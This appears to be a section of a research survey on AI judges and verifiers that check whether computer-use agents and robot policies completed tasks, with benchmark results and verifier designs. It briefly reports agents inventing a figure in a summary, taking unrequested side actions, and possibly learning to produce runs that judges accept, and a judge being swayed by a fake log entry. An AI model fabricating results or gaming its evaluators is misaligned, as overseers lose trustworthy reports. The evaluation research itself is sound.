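The model completed 47% of the tasks as an agent. When it judged those runs without thinking, it was right 65% of the time, 12 points better than always answering "failure". It accepted 90% of the successes and rejected 47% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 68.5%. Keeping only the runs it accepted would raise the share of successes from 47% to 60%.

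This model has a real but modest gap, and because each task was run only once, the gap holds only for the pooled runs.

Gemini's low TNR doesn't seem to come mainly from favouring its own work. It rejected 47% of the failures, while on the same runs GPT-4.1 rejected 52%, Qwen3-32B 49% and Llama 4 Maverick 42%. Some mistakes came from weaknesses that the agent and the judge shared. In one task, both the agent and the improved judge miscounted the objects in a picture.

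Evidence from other tests of self-judging is mixed. In *WebVoyager*, Claude 3 Opus gave its own agent a success rate of 61.6%, while GPT-4V and GPT-4o gave the same agent 52.8% and 55.4%. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared judges on phone tasks. GPT-5-mini wrongly accepted 23.3% of the failed runs from its own model family and 8.7% of those from other agents. Little of this difference seems to be favouritism, since judges based on four other models showed nearly the same difference, presumably because the failures from GPT-5-mini's family were more convincing. Only 2.1 percentage points of the difference were specific to GPT-5-mini, which is well within the margin of error.

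Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 8.8 points harsher on its own family, relative to the other judges. GPT-5-mini favoured its own family by 11 points when it used the simplest of the six judging methods, though the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 21. A model may therefore judge its own runs leniently in one set-up and not in another.

### Newer judges

Replacing an old model with a newer one doesn't always make a better judge. Rosset and colleagues ran the WebVoyager and WebJudge methods with their usual models and then with GPT-5.2, on two sets of runs by Microsoft's Fara-7B web agent:

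| Method and model | TPR / TNR, 140 runs | Youden's index | TPR / TNR, 106 runs | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 76% / 55% | 0.31 | 88% / 40% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 56% / 90% | 0.46 | 82% / 72% | 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 67% / 78% | 0.45 | 88% / 60% | 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 43% / 93% | 0.36 | 71% / 74% | 0.45 |

With GPT-5.2, both methods accepted many fewer failures but also rejected more successes. The WebVoyager method improved overall, but WebJudge became stricter without getting better at telling successes from failures. The samples are small, and Rosset and colleagues were comparing the two methods with their own verifier, but the pattern matches that found by Andrade and colleagues, whose stronger judges were also stricter.

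Newer models judge the older web runs well. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on AgentRewardBench using AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored about 0.92, and Anthropic's Opus about 0.93. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained a much smaller judge, with 9 billion parameters, which scored 0.935 on AgentRewardBench but only 0.808 on the computer-use benchmark CUAStepBench. A high score on AgentRewardBench is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do well on harder runs.

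Even on AgentRewardBench, the newer judges were poor at noticing unintended side effects, such as an extra product in an order. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, their F1 scores were 27% to 34% for side effects and 84% to 90% for noticing that an agent was repeating itself. Only 19 runs had side effects, so the side-effect scores are imprecise, but the difference is large.

On desktop tasks, the main problem is still that judges accept failed runs. *OSReward* (2026) reports accuracies of about 90% on its own benchmark for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting tested improved its accuracy only from 89.0% to 90.4%. But when eight judges assessed runs from OSWorld, 88% of their errors were failed runs that they accepted. On runs of more than 16 steps, their accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failures they accepted rose from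 20% to 37%.

This seems to contradict Andrade and colleagues, who found that judges recognised failures more easily in long runs. The evidence given to the judges probably explains much of the difference. Their judges received the whole run, while the *OSReward* judges received only the last five screenshots, which are often not enough to confirm that a long task is complete.

Judges also struggle when they can't rely on differences in difficulty between tasks. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that work with files and software tools rather than mainly through a screen. It includes only tasks on which some attempts passed and others failed, so a judge couldn't score well just by recognising tasks that agents always fail. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved balanced accuracies of 48% to 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 91.5% of the successes,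 but the published figures imply that it rejected only about 21% of the failures. The evidence differs from a series of screenshots, so these results don't carry over directly to web agents, but they show that leniency isn't confined to older models or to misread images.

### Long runs that did the wrong task well

Many failed runs contain obvious signs of failure, such as loops and error pages. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose runs lack these signs. Each run is a recording of a person competently doing a desktop task, and a judge must decide whether that task matches the instruction.

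Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions, *A* and *B*, and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Instruction *A* with recording *A* should be a success, and so should *B* with *B*. Swapping the recordings produces two failures. In one example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports the logo as instructed.

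This gave 850 possible successes and 850 possible failures. Reviewers kept all the failures but discarded 327 of the successes because they couldn't resolve doubts about them, which suggests that judging long recordings is hard for people too. The final benchmark has 1,373 items (523 successes and 850 failures) from 166 hours of recordings on Windows, macOS and Linux. The median recording has 121 steps, and most tasks involve two applications. Each recording took about seven hours of work to make and review.

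Lù and colleagues set 162 items aside for development and divided the rest by difficulty. Three open models each judged every item eight times. An item went into the hard subset if at most 18 of its 24 verdicts were correct. The hard subset has 528 items, and the simpler one has 683.

They then tested 11 other models, most of them in two ways. A direct judge received the instruction, the actions and reduced-size screenshots all at once. A judge with tools could search the recording and open whichever screenshots it chose. These are some of the results:

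| Judge | Successes accepted, hard | Failures rejected, hard | Balanced accuracy, hard | Balanced accuracy, simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5, direct | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
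| Qwen 3.6 27B, tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, direct | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, tools | 61.7% | 31.9% | 46.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.5 with tools did best on the hard subset, at 80.9%. It rejected 90% of the failures but also 28% of the successes. Its errors were mostly rejected successes, whereas Andrade and colleagues had found judges accepting failures, so not all VLM judges show agreement bias. Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, mostly erred by accepting failures when it judged directly.

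Tools helped GPT-5.5, hurt Qwen and made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 opened an average of about 12 screenshots per recording, which cost about $0.40. The judges with tools also ran in different software and could open larger images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting judges choose their own screenshots.

The scores on the hard subset depend heavily on how Lù and colleagues chose it. Gemma 4 31B scored below chance there but 87.5% on the simpler items, so it can judge some recordings but seems to make many of the same mistakes as the three models that defined the hard subset. The ranking of the judges is more meaningful than the percentages alone, since it changed little when any one of those three models defined the subset by itself. GPT-5.5 had the best score on the hard subset, but combining the two subsets would give a balanced accuracy of roughly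 87% for GPT-5.5 with tools, 86% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 88% for Qwen 3.6 27B judging directly.

The benchmark also shows that the final screen can be too little evidence for judging success. On a sample of 524 items, Qwen 3.6 27B had a balanced accuracy of 49.1% when it received only the instruction and the last screenshot, which is no better than guessing. With the instruction and the full list of actions but no screenshots, it reached 57.7%. When it received the full recording without the instruction, it accepted 99% of the items, as expected, since every recording shows somebody completing a reasonable task.

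Side effects were again the hardest failures to identify. Lù and colleagues asked judges to reject failed runs and name the type of failure. GPT-5.5 rejected and correctly classified 24% of the runs with harmful side effects, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 12%. These rates are a lower limit on detection, because a judge could reject a run for the right reason and still choose the wrong category. But judges did accept some of these runs. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run in which the person finished the requested project update but also posted it to a channel for all staff, which the instruction hadn't asked for. GPT-5.5 rejected the same run. Claude Opus 4.7 also rejected a correct run, on the mistaken grounds that the person had saved a copy of some code in the wrong folder.

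*AgentHorizon* can't show how well judges would do on an ordinary mixture of agent failures. Agents crash, get stuck and drift away from the task, and those failures may be easier to recognise than a recording of a slightly different task done competently. Failures may be harder to recognise if an agent has learned to produce runs that judges accept. Lù and colleagues didn't measure how often independent annotators agree on the labels, so we don't know how close to 100% a perfect judge would score.

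The benchmark also does not measure the generation-verification gap, because people carried out all the tasks and there is no record of how often GPT-5.5 or any other model could complete them. A model with a balanced accuracy of 80.9% might fail most of these tasks or complete nearly all of them. Measuring the gap would require GPT-5.5 to attempt the same instructions several times each in the same software, and then judge its own attempts.

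## How verifiers are built to find the evidence

A judge that receives a fixed set of screenshots and one prompt can be wrong even if it reads every image correctly. It may adjust its criteria for success to match what the agent did, or overlook the one screenshot among fifty that matters. The evidence may also be in a file that no screenshot shows. Newer verifiers address these problems by doing more work before giving a verdict, and the most thorough ones operate the computer themselves.

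### Writing down the standard first

VLM judges often accept flawed runs even though they can describe what a good run would look like. Andrade and colleagues therefore split the judgment into two requests, a method they call self-grounded verification.

In the first request, the model receives only the task and the opening screenshot and describes how people typically do such a task. For the phone case, a useful description would mention comparing prices. In the second request, the model receives the whole run and the description it wrote, then outputs its reasoning and a verdict. The instructions include a warning that the description may contain irrelevant points.

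Let *q* be the task, *s*<sub>0</sub> the opening screenshot, *τ* the full run and *C* the instructions, whose wording differs between requests. A plain judge draws its output *y* from

*P*(*y* | *q*, *τ*, *C*).

Self-grounded verification draws a description *k̂* first and then the output:

*k̂* ∼ *P*(*k* | *q*, *s*<sub>0</sub>, *C*)

*y* ∼ *P*(*y* | *q*, *τ*, *C*, *k̂*)

The run *τ* doesn't appear in the expression for *k̂*, so the agent's behaviour can't influence the standard. These are the results for four of the judges on VisualWebArena and OSWorld together:

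| Judge | TPR, plain → two requests | TNR, plain → two requests | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% | 0.36 → 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% → 89% | 44% → 54% | 0.36 → 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 55% → 76% | 0.49 → 0.64 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% | 0.64 → 0.72 |

GPT-4.1 mini gained the most. The share of failures it rejected rose by 25 points, and its accuracy rose by 14 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two requests helped more than thinking did. With thinking alone, its Youden's index was 0.56.

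Writing the description in a separate request seems to matter more than the description itself. On VisualWebArena, Andrade and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the same kind of description and then judge the run in one response, and its true negative rate (TNR) rose only from 47% to 49%. Using two requests with nearly the same prompts raised the TNR to 67%, and a dedicated prompt for the first request raised it to 71%. When the model can already see the run, it tends to write a description that fits it.

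The description can be fairly poor. The TNR was still 69% when the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote it, and 68% when Andrade and colleagues added random noise to it. Combining descriptions from three model families raised the TNR to 76%.

The method also rejects more real successes. On VisualWebArena, where 47% of the runs succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Flash's TPR fell from 90% to 84%. Per 100 runs, it rejected about 3 more successes, but also about 13 more failures. Some of the newly rejected successes were lucky purchases that the script had passed.

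In other cases, the verifier was plainly wrong. In one supervised run, an answer from either Ohio or Pennsylvania would have satisfied the user, but the verifier required the cheapest option across both states. The agent's first answer had been correct, and it ran out of steps trying to meet this requirement.

Better standards don't fix misread images either. In another run, the verifier caught that the agent had stopped without submitting a required comment, but missed that the agent had miscounted the red keys in a picture and written in the wrong place.

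### A rubric and the right screenshots

The Ohio mistake is an example of a requirement that the verifier added to the task. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft ran into this problem repeatedly while building their Universal Verifier, which they released in April 2026. It replaces the loose description with a scored list of criteria, called a rubric, and searches the whole run for evidence on each one. It takes the task, the list of actions, all the screenshots and the agent's final answer, and works as follows:

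1. A model writes the rubric from the task alone, before it has access to the run.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. The result is a grid with one row per screenshot and one column per criterion.
3. For each criterion, the program keeps the few most relevant screenshots, and a model extracts the evidence from them. If two screenshots are equally relevant, the later one takes precedence.
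4. A model scores the run against the rubric twice, once from the agent's text and actions alone and once with the evidence from the screenshots. If the two disagree, the screenshots decide.
5. A separate pass looks for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate.
6. A model gives a verdict on the outcome, and another pass locates and classifies the agent's errors.

Writing the rubric before scoring prevents the same bias that self-grounded verification prevents. In early versions of the verifier, one request produced both the rubric and the scores, and the model wrote criteria to suit what the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement during development.

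Many early rubrics contained criteria that the task did not require. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville and find songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed under that rubric, but scored 5 out of 6 and passed once the extra criteria were removed.

Rubrics could also deduct points several times for a single mistake. In one task, the agent had to find the longest last name among the members of two boy bands and report that member's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, which is one letter longer, and then correctly reported Timberlake's net worth. The improved rubric deducts points for the wrong name but not again for the net worth. The outcome is still a failure because the user gets the wrong answer.

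The verifier therefore reports two scores. The process score is

*r*<sub>process</sub> = (points earned) / (points available),

where both sums include only the criteria that apply. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are none, the criterion for ordinary blueberries counts only if the shop has no organic ones. The outcome verdict is simply success or failure. An agent that finds the right product and then reports that a login page has blocked it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

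Scoring a run both with and without its screenshots helps catch invented claims. In one run, an agent summarised a research paper and reported an improvement of 6.2%, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. The claim looked plausible, and a person could easily have missed the error.

The side-effect pass covers mistakes that are hard to list in advance. For example, one agent was asked to compare two shops' delivery times for a coolant sensor, but it also put the sensor in the cart. A rubric about delivery times would have no criterion for that extra action.

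### How well the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a benchmark they built from 246 runs by Microsoft's Fara-7B web agent. Their own experts labelled 140 of the runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the other 106. On the 140 expert-labelled runs, the verifier accepted 1% of the failures, compared with 45% for the WebVoyager judge and 22% for WebJudge. Its kappa was 0.64, compared with 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge and 0.44 for WebJudge. But it rejected 32% of the successes.

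The Universal Verifier used GPT-5.2, a newer model than the other two judges had. But giving them GPT-5.2 as well mostly made them stricter and left both far behind, so Rosset and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the design. Their tests of the Universal Verifier with older models support this, but also show that the very low false positive rate depends on the model:

| Model | Older judge, Youden's index | Universal Verifier, TPR / TNR | Universal Verifier, Youden's index |
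|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 (WebVoyager) | 88% / 64% | 0.52 |
| o4-mini | 0.45 (WebJudge) | 75% / 85% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.46 (WebVoyager) | 72% / 100% | 0.72 |

With every model, the Universal Verifier was better at telling successes from failures. With GPT-4o, though, it still accepted 36% of the failures. (The 100% in the last row comes from a separate test, while the 1% false positive rate is an average over three.)

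The verifier is likely to do somewhat worse on other data. The published rates imply that the internal set has only about 59 failures, so a verifier that generally mistakes a few percent of failures for successes could easily have made no such errors on this set. Rosset and colleagues also used the set to develop the verifier, and their experts labelled it by the same guidelines that the verifier follows.

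On the Browserbase runs, which are a more independent test, the verifier accepted 8% of the failures and 69% of the successes. Its kappa of 0.58 is about as high as the agreement between two annotators, and Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

But those are the annotators' revised labels, given after they saw the verifier's reasoning. Against their original labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, well below the annotators' agreement with each other. The verifier had rejected 62% of the runs they first considered successes.

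Some of those rejections were right. In one run, the agent had to list neighbourhood maps for Brooklyn. It found the right page and extracted the names but never gave them to the user. An annotator who had leaned towards success changed their mind after reading the verifier's explanation. The verifier's real performance on these runs is probably between the two sets of figures. The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs were successes by the later labels, so the share of successes the verifier accepts is uncertain.

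### Can an AI agent design the verifier?

The Universal Verifier consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, which one expert refined over three weeks and 32 experiments. Rosset and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do the expert's work. They deleted the prompts, kept the code and gave Claude Opus 4.6 the general design principles. The agent could change the prompts, run the verifier on the internal set and see whether kappa improved. The system undid any change that increased false positives, and a second agent checked that the prompts didn't contain memorised test examples.

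After about a day, the agent's version levelled off at a kappa of about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of the quality in 5% of the time, though the ratio of the two kappas is closer to 80%.

The agent mostly fixed individual errors by adjusting thresholds or tightening the wording, while the expert looked for a common cause. For example, when the verifier marked runs as failures over minor problems, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, the expert added a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures. Rules of this kind produced the largest gains.

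When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved on the expert's best result. Its most useful change was to pass the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If the score was at least 95%, the verifier then had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the run. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 when the agent ran identical prompts several times.

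### Looking at the machine itself

A verifier that searches only the screenshots can't find evidence that they don't contain. Sun and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong designed *VeriCUA*, released in October 2026, to inspect the computer or phone after the agent has finished.

The verifier first explores the environment, for instance by identifying the relevant apps, folders and databases on a phone. It then writes a rubric based on the task and what it found. Exploring first prevents a common error in automatic checks, which is to look for a file where the app never stores it. The verifier uses the location only to guide its search, not as a requirement in the rubric.

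The verifier then chooses a check for each open requirement. It can take a new screenshot, read a file, query a database or write a small program that combines several reads. It can only read, and the software compares the relevant files before and after each check to confirm that nothing changed.

Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict:

- A requirement counts as met if at least one reading of stored data, such as a file or database record, confirms it.
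- A requirement counts as unmet if two separate checks contradict it.
- Otherwise, the requirement is unknown.

The run succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, the verifier abstains. In one example, the task was to record one video, but the agent recorded three. A VLM judge and an automatically written script both passed the run. *VeriCUA* rejected it after reading the phone's list of media files.

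Sun and colleagues compared the three methods on OSWorld, on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld and on ScienceBoard, which uses scientific desktop software. All of them ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and abstentions counted as "failure":

| Benchmark | Verifier | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Runs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | VLM judge | 75.0% | 27.9% | 100% |
| | Generated script | 78.1% | 25.9% | 100% |
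| | *VeriCUA* | 71.3% | 13.9% | 78% |
| AndroidWorld | VLM judge | 69.7% | 15.4% | 100% |
| | Generated script | 84.8% | 16.9% | 100% |
| | *VeriCUA* | 87.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| ScienceBoard | VLM judge | 60.0% | 24.8% | 100% |
| | Generated script | 72.5% | 21.7% | 100% |
| | *VeriCUA* | 60.0% | 5.4% | 70% |

*VeriCUA* accepted the fewest failures on all three. The VLM judge was a weak baseline, however, because it received only the task and the final screenshot and had to answer in one word. The generated script is a better comparison, since it also had full access to the machine. The generated script trailed *VeriCUA* most on ScienceBoard, where scripts written without first inspecting the software often queried the wrong place.

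Abstaining also lowers the false positive rate, because a verifier can't wrongly accept a run it doesn't judge. On OSWorld, the published rates imply that *VeriCUA* abstained on about 79 of the 361 runs, and that roughly 42 of them were successes. It wrongly rejected only about 4 successes, so nearly all the successes it missed were runs it abstained on. If a person reviewed those runs, very few successes would be lost.

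*VeriCUA* had 28 false positives on OSWorld, but Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of them to the benchmark's own script, which had marked successful runs as failures. Some of the other methods' false positives may have the same cause, so the gap between the methods could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

*VeriCUA* decided far more AndroidWorld runs when it could check stored data as well as the screen. With the screen alone, it decided 45% of the runs and accepted 57.6% of the successes. When it could also read files and databases, it decided 82% and accepted 87.9%, with the same number of false positives.

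*VeriCUA* also works on recordings, where there is no machine left to inspect. It searches the screenshots forwards for evidence of success and backwards for evidence of failure, and falls back on an ordinary VLM verdict if it can't settle the question. The benefit is much less clear on recordings. On the full OSReward benchmark, *VeriCUA* had an accuracy of 87.2%, while the benchmark's own single-request judge reached 87.0% with the same model and had a higher balanced accuracy (88.2% against 86.3%). On the hardest 284 runs, *VeriCUA* was more accurate than that judge (70.4% against 57.0%), but a single request to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well, at 69.7%.

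### Checking as agent work

A verifier that operates a computer needs many of the skills of the agent it is judging. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a verifier checking whether an agent had switched on Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The screenshots were inconclusive, so the verifier opened the system menu and found the switch still off. It confirmed this with a few typed commands and rejected the run. Checking the switch this way and turning it on both require finding the right menu, and turning it on takes only one more click.

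For other tasks, the gap between doing and checking is wider. If an agent has to add notes to every slide of a presentation, a verifier can stop as soon as it finds one slide without notes, because that proves the agent failed. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this example in a separate paper whose system is also called *VeriCUA*. When they prompted GPT-5.4 to verify such a run, it requested a comparison of every slide, and the check ended without a verdict.

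One verifier divides the work between a judge, which decides what to check and when to stop, and a second model that operates the computer. Training updates only the judge, rewarding it for correct verdicts and giving a larger reward if it reaches them without using the computer. In one test, the verifier had to confirm that a setting for presentations was off. The trained judge specified which menu to look in, and the second model found the setting in two steps. Without that hint, the second model took nine steps and never found it.

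The trained judge has only 4 billion parameters, but it agreed with the benchmarks' scripts 74.1% of the time on average across desktop, phone and web tasks, compared with 68.1% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that strategy matters more than scale. However, the judge's advantage came mainly from 100 phone runs, where its agreement rate was 77.5% and GPT-5.4's was 64.0%. On OSWorld, where the judge had trained, the two were nearly level at 82.0% and 81.9%. Before training, the small model's rate there was 73.7%, well below GPT-5.4's.

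The model that operates the computer could be small too, since versions with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters gave almost the same results. On these tasks, knowing what to look for seems to be harder than operating the computer to find it.

Similar designs exist for agents that work with files and commands rather than a screen. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), an investigator model gathers evidence and makes claims about the run, and a second model checks each claim against its original source. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) divides the work among six model roles. On 445 command-line runs, it beat the strongest plain judge it was compared with. In one case, an official benchmark had rewarded a program that broke the task's stated conditions, and the verifier produced a test that shows the program failing. Anyone can rerun such a test, so it is much closer than a screenshot to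 the certificates of complexity theory.

All this costs more than a single request, though the papers measure cost in different ways:

| Verifier | Cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Self-grounded verification, supervising a web agent | 2.2 times the tokens of the agent alone | 1.5 times with a plain judge |
| Universal Verifier, run with 47 screenshots and 3 criteria | 65 model requests | – |
| *VeriCUA* (Sun and colleagues), live phone | 39,200 tokens, 97 seconds | 16,200 tokens, 60 seconds for a generated script |
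| *VeriCUA* (Sun and colleagues), OSReward recordings | 345,000 to 378,000 tokens | 33,000 to 35,000 tokens for three simpler judges together |

The Universal Verifier makes 65 requests, but 47 of them only score a screenshot's relevance, and a smaller model can handle those in parallel. The live check uses far less compute than searching a recording, probably because one database query can replace many images.

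Several designs try to reduce the computation that verification requires. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* reads only the relevant parts of each source and investigates related criteria together. The judge trained by Wang, Lu and colleagues used 48% to 60% fewer tokens to operate the computer than GPT-5.4 did when GPT-5.4 was given worked examples.

A verifier with these tools still has an easier job than the agent on many tasks. It can stop at the first clearly unmet requirement, and it can abstain. If it has read-only access, a mistake wastes some time, whereas an agent's mistake at a checkout page could spend the user's money.

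## Judging robot tasks from images and video

A judge of physical tasks usually has only camera images to work from. When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, no file records whether the plug went all the way in, whereas a verifier of computer tasks can open a file to check whether the agent saved it.

Even so, physical tasks look like the best case for the generation-verification asymmetry. To open a drawer, a robot has to find the handle, grip it at a workable angle and pull in the right direction without slipping. A judge only has to tell an open drawer from a shut one. The robot's part is hard. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), seven policies (models that turn camera images into robot movements) made 2,518 attempts at 12 tabletop tasks, and operators scored the results. The best policy succeeded 47.6% of the time, and no policy ever pushed a cable into its holder.

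An image can hide the detail that decides the outcome. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm place a small cube in a tray with a 20 mm rim. A run failed if the arm was still holding the cube above the tray floor. The judge, an open VLM called Qwen3.8-27B, received one final image from a low camera in front of the tray. It accepted none of the 160 failures in which the cube hovered above the rim, but 148 of the 160 in which the cube hovered below the rim, where the rim hid the gap underneath. Moving the camera can replace one blind spot with another. The VLMs in the study tended to accept cubes lying on the table behind the goal when viewed from the low front camera, and hovering cubes when viewed from an oblique camera.

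Small displacements are also hard to judge. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) points out that a fully inserted peg and a partly inserted one can differ by only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace. A gripper can also look closed around an object it isn't touching. Some events leave no trace in the last frame, such as a robot dropping a cup and then standing it up again.

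### Success detection as question answering

Engineers used to build a separate success detector for each set of tasks and conditions. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as visual question answering. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on short clips paired with questions of the form "Did the robot successfully…?" and answers from human annotators. For robot tasks, they used only the first and last clips of each run, and counted the run as a success if the model judged the task not yet done in the first clip and done in the last.

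Researchers still ask the question in much the same way, but they often ask a general-purpose VLM with no extra training. Those who do train a model often have it score progress instead of answering yes or no.

### What FailBench found

In September 2026, Navasardyan and colleagues compared general models with specialised ones on FailBench, which contains 2,197 manipulation attempts from 14 public sources, 12 recorded on real robots and two in simulation. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally while a policy or a person was controlling the robot. In most of the others, someone failed on purpose or created the failure afterwards, for instance by editing the recorded movement. A detector can score well on these staged failures by recognising traces of how people made them.

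The labels come from the original sources. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced any samples with wrong or ambiguous labels. In the two simulated sources, the labels came from the simulator's own success check, and such checks are sometimes wrong too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, cites an analysis of failed episodes from one such system. In about a quarter of them, the success check either contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction hadn't mentioned.

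These are the balanced accuracies of all 13 models. The overall figure is a mean over 13 sources, because the fourteenth contains only failures. The last two columns show the sources with the lowest and highest average scores:

| Model | Type | Overall | Contact-heavy assembly | RoboFAC recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 77% | 60% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 31B | General | 75% | 58% | 95% |
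| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 69% | 49% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | General | 69% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 65% | 53% | 83% |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 63% | 53% | 70% |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 62% | 50% | 82% |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Trained for robotics | 61% | 49% | 58% |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 59% | 50% | 83% |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Trained for robotics | 54% | 50% | 57% |
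| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 51% | 50% | 53% |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detector | 50% | 49% | 43% |

Every specialised failure detector scored below every general model except the smallest. All five also scored below the models they were fine-tuned from, though the difference was under half a point for Guardian and FailSense. Guardian clearly beat its base model on the two sources its developers had built, but on the other eleven it averaged 60% and the base model 64%. Training on particular failures seems to improve performance on similar failures but reduce it elsewhere.

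Some specialised detectors scored much higher in their own papers because of how their developers measured them. RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy was 80.6%, but about 80% of the runs in its test set were failures. On FailBench's balanced sample of the same recordings, it rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes. A detector with those rates would score 81% on the original test set.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the errors, mostly those of Gemma 4 31B, whose reasoning they could inspect. They didn't count the types of failure, so their account is only rough. The models mostly caught failures involving the wrong object or colour, but mostly missed grippers that closed on nothing, grasps that slipped, and objects released in the wrong place.

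In one recording, the robot dropped an apple before reaching the bowl, which stayed empty, but Gemma's output stated that the apple was clearly visible inside it. In another, some grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera view, but two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and accepted the run as a success.

When the evidence was ambiguous, Gemma tended to judge the attempt successful, much as Andrade and colleagues' judges did with web and desktop tasks. Its wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, so too little reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. Other judges lean toward failure. *OSCAR* (2026) presents a model that generates robot videos and uses a VLM to score them. On 100 real clips labeled by humans, that VLM rejected 90% of the failures but accepted only 66% of the successes.

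A closer view helps a little. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark the part of the scene that would decide the outcome, then judge the run from images cropped to that part. Its balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7% overall, but on contact-heavy assembly it only reached 59.1%, up from 56.7%. Cropping can't show contact that the camera didn't capture. Four of the sources also include force or sound recordings, which might contain the missing evidence, but the judges didn't receive them.

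### Wrong only in the middle

An instruction can specify both a result and how the robot should reach it. In an example from *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026), a robot had to pass a pen from its left arm to its right arm and then put it in a blue plate. The right arm never took the pen. Qwen, the judge, detected this from the images, but changed its verdict when it also received a fake log entry that recorded the transfer as complete.

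If the left arm had put the pen in the plate directly, the first and last images could have looked like those of a correct run. Du and colleagues' rule of judging only the first and last clips would miss that error. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) tested whether VLMs can catch such errors when given the whole sequence. They used shuffled cups and switches instead of robots so that they could control exactly what changed.

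Suppose a ball is hidden under one of three cups. It starts in position 1, and three swaps move it to position 2, then 3, then back to 1. The correct description is "1, 2, 3, 1". The description "1, 3, 2, 1" has the same start and end, and a different series of swaps could have produced it, so only the middle shows that it is wrong. If *s*<sub>t</sub> is the true state after *t* events, *s̃*<sub>t</sub> is the state in the wrong description and *H* is the number of events, the construction requires

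*s̃*<sub>0</sub> = *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s̃*<sub>H</sub> = *s*<sub>H</sub>, and *s̃*<sub>t</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>t</sub> for at least one *t* in between.

The video shows where the ball starts and every swap, but never shows the ball again. Weng and Huang first had models score each description without writing out reasoning. They focused on six combinations of model and task that met criteria set in advance. In these, the correct description outscored one with a visibly wrong start 85% to 96% of the time. It outscored descriptions that were wrong only in the middle 46% to 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

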